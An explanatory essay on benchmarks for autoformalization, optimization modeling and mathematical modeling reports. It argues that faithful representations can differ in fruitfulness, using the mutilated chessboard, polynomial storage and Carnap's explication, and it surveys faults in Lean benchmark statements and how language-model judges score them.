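# Autoformalization and mathematical modeling benchmarks as tests of choosing a representation

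## What these benchmarks ask for

In autoformalization, an AI system translates informal mathematics into a language that a computer can check. Informal mathematics, as found in textbooks and papers, mixes prose with symbols and leaves much for the reader to fill in. Two related tasks are turning a business problem in plain English into equations that a computer can optimize, and turning an open question about the world into a written mathematical study. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, to measure how well AI systems do these tasks.

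In each case the system has to choose a representation, a way of writing down a problem or concept with its own objects, variables, definitions and constraints. Usually several representations are correct, but some can be much more useful afterwards than others.

### One theorem and one word problem

A problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for all n. Lean, a language and program for writing and checking proofs, allows a short statement of it:

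```lean
theorem no_such_function
    (f : ℕ → ℕ)
    (hf : ∀ n, f (f n) = n + 1987) :
    False := by sorry
```

The variable f is a function from natural numbers to natural numbers (in Lean these include zero). The line labelled hf is the hypothesis that f has the forbidden property. The conclusion, just before the := sign, is False, which means that assuming such a function exists leads to a contradiction. The word sorry stands in for the missing proof, so Lean can check the form of a statement before anyone proves it. A statement type-checks when Lean accepts it as well formed. This requires that the syntax is correct, each function receives arguments of the right kind, and every name is defined in the file or in Mathlib, the large shared library of Lean definitions and theorems.

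An invented but typical example of the business problem is a workshop that makes tables and chairs. A table takes 5 hours of work and earns $70, and a chair takes 2 hours and earns $25. The workshop has 40 hours, and it must make at least two chairs for every table. How many of each should it make to earn the most?

```
choose       t, c   (whole numbers, 0 or more)
maximize     70t + 25c
subject to   5t + 2c ≤ 40
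             c ≥ 2t
```

Here t and c are the decision variables, 70t + 25c is the objective, and the remaining conditions are constraints. An optimization problem written out in these parts is a formulation. Its feasible set consists of all choices of the variables that satisfy every constraint. This one is also a mixed-integer program, the name for an optimization problem in which some variables (here both) must be whole numbers. A few lines of Python hand it to a solver, a program that searches for the optimum of a formulation:

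```python
from pulp import LpProblem, LpVariable, LpMaximize
p = LpProblem("workshop", LpMaximize)
t = LpVariable("tables", lowBound=0, cat="Integer")
c = LpVariable("chairs", lowBound=0, cat="Integer")
p += 70*t + 25*c         # objective
p += 5*t + 2*c <= 40     # hours of work
p += c >= 2*t            # two chairs per table
p.solve()
```

The best plan is 4 tables and 10 chairs, for $530. Solvers usually start with the relaxation, the easier problem left after dropping the whole-number requirement. Its optimum here is $533.33, at about 4.4 tables and 8.9 chairs, which is an upper bound on what any whole-number plan can earn. Every whole-number plan earns a multiple of $5, so none can earn more than $530.

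### Formal statements and program specifications

The simplest version of the first task is to translate one informal statement into one Lean declaration, with `sorry` in place of the proof. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) uses 227 statements from four university textbooks. Each declaration must compile with Mathlib, omit the proof and make the same claim as the source. The answer being graded is called the candidate. Many benchmarks also include a reference, a trusted answer to compare the candidate with, but these textbooks contain no formal code, and one statement may have several acceptable Lean versions.

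The Olympiad problem can be formalized in several ways. One could state that no f has the property, instead of assuming such an f and concluding False. One could also define f on all the integers and add a hypothesis that it sends non-negative numbers to non-negative numbers. These versions are logically equivalent, meaning that each can be proved from the others, but the last one adds a condition to keep track of in every later proof.

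Word problems leave more to decide. A school problem in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes girls who line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and asks how many would be left over in rows of four. The prompt includes the answer, 3, so that there is a claim to formalize. The formal version omits the girls and the rows, and states that if a natural number n leaves remainder 7 on division by 8, it leaves remainder 3 on division by 4.

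The answerer also has to choose how general to be and supply hypotheses that the source takes for granted. One exercise in *ProofNet* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) concerns a subspace and its orthogonal complement. Orthogonality requires an inner product, which the exercise does not mention because the textbook's readers know it is there. A language model wrote the theorem for an arbitrary vector space over an arbitrary field, where the orthogonal complement has no meaning. The reference formalization adds the inner product and covers the real and complex cases together. Library conventions can also make a formalization false. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. Zhang and colleagues found that this made a natural-looking Lean version of a fact about matrix groups false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every hypothesis but does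 not contain the identity.

In research mathematics, some of these choices have already been made. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (Poiroux, Weiss et al., 2025) collects 619 pairs of informal and formal statements from six research projects, where a new theorem has to build on definitions that the project's members wrote earlier. Systems struggled with this material unless they also received the surrounding context.

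A program specification is also a formal statement, one about code. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the answerer a plain-language description of a function and its signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output). The answerer writes a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs. One function removes the entry at position k from a list of integers. The reference precondition requires k to be smaller than the length of the list. The postcondition requires the output to be one entry shorter, the entries before position k to stay the same, and every later entry to move one place left.

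Even a function as familiar as the Fibonacci numbers can be specified in quite different ways. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows two. The first requires the program's output at n + 2 to equal the sum of its outputs at n and n + 1, which is almost the program itself. The second uses three rules to define a relation between positions and values, and requires the program's input and output to satisfy that relation. *CLEVER* uses the second style for its reference specifications so that a system cannot copy the specification and present it as an implementation. *AuXSpec* (2026) asks for both styles: a declarative postcondition that describes correct outputs independently of any method, and an executable one that Lean can run on test cases.

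Two further decisions come up in nearly every specification, according to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean. The writer must decide how strong to make the specification so that it admits every valid program but excludes wrong ones, and must choose one reading of a description that may allow several.

### Optimization formulations

The second task is to turn a problem description into a formulation and then into solver code. *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (2024) treats these as two separate steps and regards the first as generally much harder. Some benchmarks put the numbers in the text, as the workshop example does. Others describe only the structure and supply the data separately. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* that this second arrangement is more common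 in industry, because a company can reuse the same formulation with new data.

The answerer chooses the variables. In the workshop example, the answerer might let e be the number of chairs beyond two per table. The objective then becomes 120t + 25e, the hours constraint becomes 9t + 2e ≤ 40, and the rule about chairs simplifies to e ≥ 0. The best plan is still 4 tables and 10 chairs. The answerer must also notice what the description leaves out, such as the requirement that the number of tables be whole.

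Larger problems call for variables that do not correspond to anything a manager decides directly. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a power company planning which generating units to run over five hours. One yes-or-no variable records whether a unit is on in a given hour, and a numeric variable records its output. The formulation then adds a second yes-or-no variable for whether the unit has just started. A constraint requires this variable to be at least the unit's on/off value this hour minus its value the hour before. The extra variable allows the objective to include start-up costs while remaining a simple sum.

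Collections of such problems have multiplied. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their methods on nine benchmarks with a total of 2,634 problems.

### Modeling reports

The third task is the most open-ended. Its problems come from mathematical modeling contests, in which teams receive a real-world question and write a report. Suppose the question is where a county should station its ambulances. One team might treat it as an optimization problem and minimize the average distance to a call. Another might simulate random emergencies and look at the worst delays, and a third might first forecast where the population will be in ten years. Each team would need different data and have to defend different assumptions, and a judge could reasonably rate any of the reports highly.

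*How Far Are We?* (2026) compares language models with human experts on a Chinese postgraduate contest in which only about 1.0 to 1.5% of participants win gold medals. It notes that such problems have several valid approaches and no single correct answer. In the benchmark of *ModelingAgent* (2025), judges assess only the final report, so it has to set out the assumptions, the mathematics, the solution and the analysis. Here the answerer also has to make the question itself precise, by deciding which measurable quantity will stand for a vague aim like good ambulance cover.

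### Where the tasks came from

Attempts to translate informal mathematics automatically are older than large language models. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, trace them to work from 2014 and the word "autoformalization" to 2018. The turn to language models came in May 2022, when Wu and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex a few example translations followed by a new competition problem, and asked for a statement in Isabelle, a proof-checking system comparable to Lean. Codex translated the Olympiad problem above perfectly, and it translated 38 of 150 randomly chosen problems (25.3%) correctly. Its most common error was failing to connect an informal idea with its formal definition. For instance, it wrote "linear f" as though Isabelle already had that concept under that name.

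The same team compared language models using BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short runs of words a candidate shares with a reference. *ProofNet*, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises with Lean statements, soon gave reason to distrust BLEU. Azerbayev and colleagues had experts grade the candidates, because there may be several ways to formalize the same statement. When they added relevant Mathlib statements to the prompt, Codex's accuracy rose from 13.4% to 16.1%, but its BLEU score fell from 25.1 to 14.8.

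The first optimization benchmark came from a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,101 short word problems, 289 of them reserved for testing. Teams first tagged the parts of the text that named variables, limits and other elements of the problem. They then wrote the objective and constraints, which the organizers matched one by one against a reference. The winning team scored 0.899 on the second part. The organizers later tested ChatGPT without any special training, and it scored 0.927, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because experts checked ChatGPT's answers by hand.

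Systems have improved a lot since. On the textbook statements of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each produce Lean that compiles about 95% of the time, and a language-model judge accepts 83% of the statements as faithful for each model. The 83% figure understates their accuracy, because a closer review of the 54 compiling answers that the judge rejected attributed only 4 to translation errors.

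### Well formed, faithful, fruitful

The first of three separate questions about any candidate is whether it is well formed. A Lean statement is well formed if it type-checks, and a formulation is well formed if the solver accepts the code and runs. A computer can check either in seconds.

A formal statement is faithful if it expresses what the informal source meant, which type-checking cannot establish. The *ProofNet* paper includes an example that type-checks but is not faithful. The exercise is to show that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup (a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p) for some prime p that divides 312. The printed Lean version asks only for some natural number p and omits the condition that p divides 312. One may then take p = 5, for which the subgroup contains only the identity and is therefore normal. The Lean statement is well formed and true,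 but it can be proved without solving the exercise. Mensfelt and colleagues distinguish the intended criterion, sameness of meaning, from the computable check that stands in for it. That check may compare final answers or prove equivalence to a reference, and each method misses different kinds of errors.

A representation is fruitful when it makes later work, such as a proof, a computation or a new result, easier than other faithful representations do. For a definition, much of that work is in downstream statements, the later definitions and theorems that use it. Mensfelt and colleagues end their paper by remarking that in practice "we judge successful formalization by its fruits", and ask whether it helps to solve problems or reveals new connections. However, their formal definition of the task requires only that the formalization keep the original meaning. The 2024 autoformulation paper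 likewise allows for many measures of a formulation's quality but uses correctness as its primary example.

Machine-learning researchers call the trusted answers in a dataset its ground truth. In most of the benchmarks above, the ground truth is partial, with firm answers to the first two questions and none to the third. For the workshop, a benchmark could store the number 530, and both formulations would pass. There would be no way to tell from the stored answer which formulation is better, or which would still solve quickly with ten thousand products instead of two. Similarly, a reference statement in Lean fixes a meaning in the form its writer happened to choose, but gives no information about how well that form serves later proofs. For modeling reports, even the second question has no firm answer, because the source does not determine a single meaning to be faithful to.

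"Firm" also needs qualification, because some published references contain errors. In an earlier version of their paper, *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024), Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 references in the published Lean 4 versions of *ProofNet*. The 2026 audit flagged 80 of the 161 reference specifications in *CLEVER* at least once, and Xiao and colleagues found errors in at least 26.4% of the *NL4Opt* test problems. Both Poiroux's group and Xiao's have released corrected datasets. But a corrected reference is still only one of several faithful representations, and there is no record of how the others would have performed.

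## Why two correct representations can differ in fruitfulness

Two faithful representations of a problem have the same answer, but one can take far more work to solve. A puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946 has become a standard example. Its better representation contains no information that the worse one lacks.

### A chessboard with two corners missing

In one puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off an 8 × 8 board, and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. Each domino covers two adjacent squares, and dominoes may not overlap or hang over the edge. Batchelder and Alexander (2012) pose the puzzle in *Insight Problem Solving* for a plain array of one-inch squares, without mentioning colors.

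A direct representation for a computer has one yes-or-no variable for each place where a domino could lie, and one constraint for each square, requiring exactly one domino to cover it. The board has 108 such places, and there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 31 of them. A sensible program would abandon most of these choices early, but it would still have to rule out a great many partial layouts, and their number grows rapidly with board size.

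A solver can now color the squares alternately black and white, as on a chessboard. Adjacent squares have different colors, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 squares of each color. Opposite corners have the same color, so cutting them off leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot cover the board. The argument is just as short for a board with a thousand squares on each side. The colors add no information to the plain board, since a square's color depends only on whether its row number plus its column number is even.

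The same idea solves other problems. Batchelder and Alexander describe a worm that eats through a 3 × 3 × 3 block of cheese one small cube at a time, always moving to a cube that shares a face with the last one. They ask whether it can start at a corner and eat the middle cube last. If the small cubes alternate in color and the corners are black, there are 14 black cubes and 13 white ones. A path through all 27 alternates between the colors, so it must start and end on black. The middle cube is white, so the worm cannot finish there, wherever it starts.

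Coloring does not help with every board. Suppose a full board loses the two squares next to one corner, along with two squares of the corner's own color from the far side. The board still has 30 squares of each color, so counting colors cannot rule out a domino tiling. A tiling is impossible because no domino can cover the isolated corner, which is as easy to see on a plain board as on a colored one.

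### The same board for different solvers

In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle as a hard test for programs that search for proofs. It remains hard for resolution, a common method that combines pairs of either-or statements, such as deriving "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) notes that every resolution proof for the standard yes-or-no representation has exponential size. This also affects practical software called SAT solvers, which decide whether any assignment of yes and no satisfies a list of conditions. According to *Lower bounds for set-blocked clauses proofs* (2024), modern SAT solvers essentially search for resolution proofs.

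The same variables and constraints are much easier to handle for a solver that can do arithmetic. Each square gives an equation: the variables for the dominoes that could cover it add up to 1. Suppose the solver adds the equations for all 32 squares of the more common color. Every domino covers exactly one of these squares, so each variable appears once, and the sum of all 108 variables must be 32. Adding the equations for the other color shows that the same sum must be 30. This contradiction holds even in the relaxation, where the variables need not be whole numbers, so a solver that starts there can find it without searching through layouts or being told about colors.

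The contradiction remains even if a program keeps only remainders after division by 3, because 32 leaves 2 and 30 leaves 0. *Apply All, Prove Once* reports that reasoning with such remainders is enough for compact proofs. Some of its proofs are smaller than the input formula once the board has at least 380 squares on each side. In *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021), the effort a straightforward strategy needed on the puzzle grew exponentially. Working through the board column by column greatly improved performance, and the paper notes that this did not involve reformulating the problem.

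*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) compares solvers specialized for this puzzle that write their proofs in three different formats. A baseline solver succeeded on two of five test instances, and the specialized solvers succeeded on one, three and five. The solver that succeeded on all five used VeriPB, a format that allows arithmetic on inequalities. Five instances are too few for a precise comparison, and the solvers differed in their search methods as well as their formats. Still, the results fit the theory that the difficulty of this representation depends heavily on what the solver can do with it.

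### How people find the coloring

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied human solvers in 1990. According to Öllinger and Goel (2010), in *Problem Solving*, only a few people solved the original puzzle, but it became significantly easier when the words "bread" and "butter" alternated across the squares, drawing attention to the two kinds of square. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* likewise reports that making the crucial features more salient raised the solution rate in Kaplan and Simon's study.

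Kaplan and Simon proposed that people begin with a representation that includes far too much, which leaves them too many possibilities to search. One way to narrow the search is to notice what stays the same across failed attempts. On this board, placing 30 dominoes always leaves two squares of the same color, and a person who notices this is close to the proof. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2003), in *What makes an insight problem?*, object that the account may not generalize, because it is unclear what constant feature would help with other puzzles of this kind.

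Prior knowledge also matters. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep*, found that chess players solved the puzzle more often than people who do not play chess. The two groups struggled to a similar degree with a problem about eight coins, for which chess knowledge is no help, so the difference is probably not due to general puzzle skill. The most natural explanation is that chess players already think of a board's squares as having colors.

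In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon described an extreme version of the general view, quoted in the online note *Transparent representation*: "Solving a problem simply means representing it so as to make the solution transparent." His example is number scrabble, a game in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a square with rows 2-9-4, 7-5-3 and 6-1-8, the winning triples are exactly its rows, columns and diagonals, so the game is tic-tac-toe. People who know tic-tac-toe can then play well immediately. A program that examines every possible continuation gains nothing, since the two games have the same moves and outcomes.

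### A polynomial stored in two ways

In the chessboard example, the colored board is never worse than the plain one. Often, though, each of two representations is better for some tasks. The polynomial 3 + 7x + 2x², for example, can be stored as its coefficients (3, 7, 2) or as its values at three points, such as 3, 12 and 25 at x = 0, 1 and 2. Three points are enough because only one polynomial of degree 2 or less takes given values at three different points.

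This polynomial is the product of 1 + 2x and 3 + x. Multiplying them in coefficient form means multiplying every coefficient of the first by every coefficient of the second and collecting terms. In value form, the first has values 1, 3 and 5 and the second has values 3, 4 and 5, so multiplying position by position gives the product's values, 3, 12 and 25.

Evaluating the product at a new point is easier with coefficients. At x = 10, it is (2 × 10 + 7) × 10 + 3 = 273. With values, one has to interpolate. Lagrange's formula multiplies each stored value by a weight that depends on the new point and all the stored points, then adds the results. Here the weights are 36, −80 and 45, and the sum is 108 − 960 + 1,125 = 273.

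The gap widens for longer polynomials. The table counts multiplications and divisions for two polynomials with 1,000 coefficients each, whose product needs 1,999 stored values. The counts are for exact arithmetic and the textbook methods just described. The last row uses a faster form of interpolation with weights that depend only on the stored points, so they need to be computed only once, which takes about 4 million operations.

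| Task | Coefficients | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the two polynomials | 1,000,000 | 1,999 |
| Evaluate the product at a new point | 1,998 | about 8,000,000 |
| Evaluate it with prepared weights | 1,998 | 3,999 |

Neither form is better in general. Someone who has to choose between them needs to know what the polynomial is for.

### Fruitful concepts in philosophy

Philosophers have asked a similar question about concepts. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described explication, which replaces a vague concept with a more exact one, and set four requirements for the replacement. Brun (2016) treats this as the classic account of explication.

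- **Similarity.** The new concept should apply in most of the cases where people used the old one, though considerable differences are acceptable.
- **Exactness.** The rules for using it should be precise enough to give it a place in a well-connected system of scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** It should help to state many general truths, which are empirical laws for a scientific concept and theorems for a logical one.
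- **Simplicity.** It should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

Carnap's example is the word "fish". In an older sense it covered whales and many other animals that live in water. Zoologists narrowed it to a group of cold-blooded animals with gills. They gave up some similarity to the older sense because the members of the narrower group have much more in common, so more general statements are true of all of them.

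The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity keeps the new concept relevant to the old one's purpose, while exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity are meant to make the replacement worthwhile. Fruitfulness is a matter of degree, and simplicity decides only between candidates that already satisfy the other requirements. Type-checking covers part of exactness, and a test of faithfulness is a strict version of similarity. A grader that required logical equivalence with the old meaning of "fish" would have rejected the zoologists' improvement.

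Carnap's vague starting points have no exact meaning to preserve, so they resemble modeling questions more than theorems. In *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions* (2008), the philosopher Jamie Tappenden considers definitions that are exact from the start, including those of a prime number. Under the school definition, a whole number p greater than 1 is prime if only 1 and p divide it. Under another, p is prime if, whenever p divides a product ab, it divides a or b. The two definitions are logically equivalent for whole numbers greater than 1.

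The two definitions of a prime can disagree in larger number systems. One such system consists of the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers. In it, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The only divisors of 2 in this system are ±1 and ±2, so 2 satisfies the natural extension of the school definition. But 2 divides the second product without dividing either factor, so it fails the other definition.

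The other definition describes the property that matters for unique factorization. Suppose a number has two factorizations into such primes. Any prime in the first divides the product of the second, so it must divide one of the second's factors. Matching and cancelling the primes one by one shows that the factorizations agree, apart from order and factors such as −1. Mathematicians now reserve "prime" for this property and call the other one "irreducible". Tappenden argues that mathematicians can discover which definition of a concept is the right one, and that a definition's consequences in later mathematics are part of the evidence.

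A benchmark restricted to whole numbers would give no reason to prefer either definition, because the difference showed up only in work that the school definition was not designed for.

### Fruitfulness depends on tasks, solver and budget

These examples suggest a way to make fruitfulness measurable. Choose a set of later tasks t₁ to tₖ, a solver, and a budget of time or computation. Give each task a weight w for its importance, with the weights adding up to 1. The fruitfulness of a representation r is then its average success:

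```
F(r) = w₁·s(r, t₁) + w₂·s(r, t₂) + ... + wₖ·s(r, tₖ)
```

Here s(r, t) is the probability that the solver, starting from r, completes task t within the budget. If every task would eventually succeed, one can instead average the resources used and prefer the representation with the lower average. Two representations can be compared only on the same tasks, with the same solver and budget, because changing any one of these can reverse the ranking, as in the polynomial example.

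A solver that uses the methods in the first two rows of the table needs about 1 million operations with coefficients and about 8 million with values to do one multiplication and one evaluation. For nine multiplications and one evaluation, it needs about 9 million with coefficients and still about 8 million with values, so values become the better choice.

If the solver is given the prepared weights, one multiplication and one evaluation still take about 1 million operations with coefficients, but now take about 6,000 with values.

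Suppose instead that the solver has to prepare the weights itself and must complete as many of these multiplication-and-evaluation pairs as it can within a fixed budget of operations. With 2 million operations, it completes one pair using coefficients and none using values, because preparing the weights alone takes 4 million. With 100 million operations, it completes 99 pairs using coefficients and about 16,000 using values.

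The set of tasks is the hardest of the three to choose, because nobody can list everything people will later do with a definition. A benchmark has to use a sample, such as theorems already in a library, and that sample will favor whatever the library's contributors have found interesting so far. Results can also go out of date, because a better solver may remove a difference that used to be large, as arithmetic does for the plain chessboard. Fruitfulness is still not a matter of taste, since anyone can repeat the measurement once the three choices are fixed.

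### What equal scores leave out

A grader that gives the same score to equivalent answers, such as the two workshop formulations, cannot rank them by fruitfulness. Adding more problems does not help. If two systems each answer 100 optimization problems correctly, both score 100, even if a solver needs one second for each of one system's formulations and an hour for each of the other's.

This is hard to dispute as logic, but how much it matters depends on how far equivalent representations differ in practice, which is an empirical question. Researchers have measured such differences in solving time for optimization formulations and in reuse for mathematical definitions. An ordinary score might also reward good choices indirectly, because a clumsy representation has more parts to get wrong, so a system with good judgment may make fewer errors of meaning. Testing this would require measuring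 faithfulness and fruitfulness separately and checking whether they correlate.

A metric can give two equivalent statements different scores without measuring which is more useful. BLEU, for example, scores each statement by how closely its wording matches the reference.

A translation test can reasonably leave fruitfulness out, because it need only measure translation, and a translator who improves on the source can do harm. Suppose a system must formalize the claim that dominoes cannot cover the cut board, and it instead writes that 32 is not equal to 30. Lean would prove this immediately, but it could not check the step from dominoes to colors, which is the whole mathematical idea, because that step happened outside the proof. A statement about squares and dominoes is easier for a reader to compare with the source, and it leaves the coloring to the proof, where Lean can check it.

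Converting between representations can also be easy, and where an easy conversion is known, a poor first choice does little harm. Mathlib includes both properties from Tappenden's example, as `Irreducible` and `Prime`, and a theorem that connects them for natural numbers, so a user can state a result with one and prove it with the other. For polynomials, the fast Fourier transform converts quickly between coefficients and values at specially chosen points. Software often multiplies long polynomials by converting them to values, multiplying those, and converting back.

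This defense is convincing for single theorem statements, and a benchmark that tests only those need not measure anything else. It is weaker for definitions, because later theorems depend on whichever version came first, and changing it may mean repairing all of them. It is also weaker for optimization, because a company may send the AI system's formulation to a solver unchanged. It hardly applies to modeling contests, because the question does not supply a representation to translate, and choosing one is a large part of the work.

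## Checks that need no reference answer

Most published mathematics, like the textbook statements of Zhang and colleagues, has no official Lean version to serve as a reference, so a grader has only the informal source and the candidate formalization. The grader can run Lean to see whether the candidate type-checks, and perhaps look for a proof. It can use a language model to judge whether the candidate matches the source. It can also translate the candidate back into ordinary language, formalize that translation, and check whether the two formal versions agree.

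### Type-checking and provability

Lean never receives the informal source, so neither type-checking nor a proof can show that a candidate is faithful. An unfaithful statement can be easy to prove, as in the *ProofNet* exercise on Sylow subgroups. A failed proof attempt doesn't show that a candidate is unfaithful either, because a faithful statement can be too hard for any available prover.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects examples from five benchmarks for theorem-proving systems. One comes from miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems. The original problem gives the side lengths a, b and c of a triangle, asks for a proof that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0, and asks when equality occurs. A widely used Lean version contains only the inequality. It type-checks and is true, but a system can prove it without determining when equality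 occurs.

Lean's conventions are another source of error, as with the inverse of a non-invertible matrix. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type. Subtraction of natural numbers therefore returns 0 when the result would be negative, so 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero also returns 0, so 2/0 = 0. These conventions do not make Lean inconsistent, because Mathlib's theorems include conditions such as x ≠ 0 wherever they need them. But a textbook may state that 1/x is never zero and rely on the reader to exclude x = 0, and a Lean version without that exclusion is false.

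A problem in FormalMath, a set of 5,560 problems, shows how subtraction on natural numbers can make a formal statement false. M is the set of all numbers a² + 1, and N is the set of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, every member of M is in N, and N also contains 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which can't be negative. For b = 1, 2 and 3, the difference b² − 4b should be −3, −4 and −3, but Lean makes it 0, so b² − 4b + 5 comes out as 5 instead of 2, 1 and 2. N therefore loses 1 and 2, but M still contains 2, so the formal claim that M is a subset of N is false, and N is a subset of M instead.

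A missing hypothesis can also make a statement false. One of the 100 combinatorics problems in CombiBench is to prove that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is colored red, there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version allowed the points to coincide, and if all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point. A later version requires the points to be distinct.

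Dropping a hypothesis can be harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a *ProofNet* exercise as defective because its Lean version omits the condition that the vector space V is finite-dimensional. Given a linear map T on V, the exercise asks for a subspace U that intersects the null space of T only at zero and whose image under T is the range of T. Such a U exists even when V is infinite-dimensional, because every subspace has a complement. The Lean version is a true and more general theorem, and whether it counts as faithful depends on how far the grader lets a formalization depart from the original statement.

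Contradictory hypotheses are the most deceptive fault, because anything follows from a contradiction. Another FormalMath problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version left out the word "positive":

```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n : ℕ, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
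    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
  have h := ha 0    -- this is 0 = 1
  simp at h
```

Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so at n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1. The last two lines are a complete proof that uses no number theory. They would also prove that n never divides aₙ.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Programs can search for some of these faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote checkers that scan a statement for risky patterns, such as a division or a subtraction of natural numbers. For each one, the checker tries to prove the condition that would make the expression safe, for instance that the divisor is not zero, and flags the expression if it fails. Other checkers look for counterexamples, for hypotheses that contradict each other, and for axioms. A Lean file asserts an axiom without proof, so a prover could simply cite it.

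The team ran the checkers on 13 released versions of the five benchmarks and obtained 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 come with evidence that a machine can verify, such as a counterexample.

Neither number is an error rate. The 13 versions include copies and subsets of the same problems. For example, two versions of miniF2F contain identical formalizations, so their 74 findings count twice. The table avoids this double counting by giving one version of each benchmark. One statement can also trigger several checkers. Many findings are false alarms, because a checker may not recognize a condition that rules out the bad case. A language model that reviewed the findings on ProverBench, a set of 325 problems, dismissed 35% of them.

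| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Certified by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath (full set) | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| miniF2F (an early Lean 4 version) | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| *ProofNet* (before correction) | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

ProverBench has so many certified faults mainly because its files contain 199 axioms. For the other benchmarks, the last column greatly underestimates the number of unfaithful statements. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), about 40% of miniF2F's formal statements contained an error. Poiroux and colleagues also needed more than automatic checks to find the 118 mistakes they reported in *ProofNet*. They read every statement, searched for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses, ran a prover, and inspected its proofs for signs that it had exploited a flaw. They did this three times. An automatic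 checker of this kind cannot certify that a statement is unfaithful if the statement is true and provable.

Faulty formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues hand-corrected 20 problems with certified faults, all of them unprovable as written. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of them before the corrections, and afterward solved three and two respectively. Weakened statements raise scores, and the provers' pass rates on *ProofNet* fell when the team switched to the corrected version. The two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score is no evidence that the statements are sound.

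A surprisingly easy proof can be a sign that a formal statement is weaker than the intended problem. Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed that this version was weaker than the question Erdős intended until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

### How language-model judges compute a score

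A judge reads the informal source alongside the candidate, so it can catch faults that type-checking cannot. One exercise in the study by Zhang and colleagues states that a complex analytic function g on a connected region has a logarithm exactly when g is never zero and takes every loop in the region to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The candidate's version of the second condition required only that some shrinkable loop exist, which is always true because a loop may stay at one point. The candidate therefore implied that every g without zeros has a logarithm, which is false for g(z) = z on the plane without zero. It compiled, but both judges gave it 4 out of 10.

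There are several ways to turn a language model's reading into a score. *FormalAlign* (2024) trains a model for the purpose and then uses the model's internal numbers:

```
certainty  = exp( (log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log pₙ) / n )
similarity = cosine of the angle between two vectors,
             one for the source and one for the Lean statement
score      = (certainty + similarity) / 2
```

Here pⱼ is the probability that the model assigns to the j-th token (a short piece of text) of the Lean statement, given the informal source and the tokens before it. Certainty is a kind of average probability per token. The model computes the vectors in the second line internally as it processes the text.

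A small error changes an average over tokens only slightly. Suppose a statement has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, so that certainty is 0.9. If one token is instead a wrong sign with probability 0.1, certainty falls only to 0.88. A correct statement in unusual notation can score much lower. If every token has probability 0.6, certainty is 0.6. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, tested the certainty score with a threshold of 0.3 on 367 labeled *ProofNet* statements. Only 20 passed, and 16 of those were wrong.

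LeanScorer, a method from 2025, uses a general language model instead. The model breaks the statement into components and judges how faithfully the candidate formalizes each one. LeanScorer then combines these judgments into a score, and the candidate passes if the score reaches a threshold such as 0.6. This method is good at detecting a fault in a single component, but it can miss contradictions between hypotheses that each look reasonable alone.

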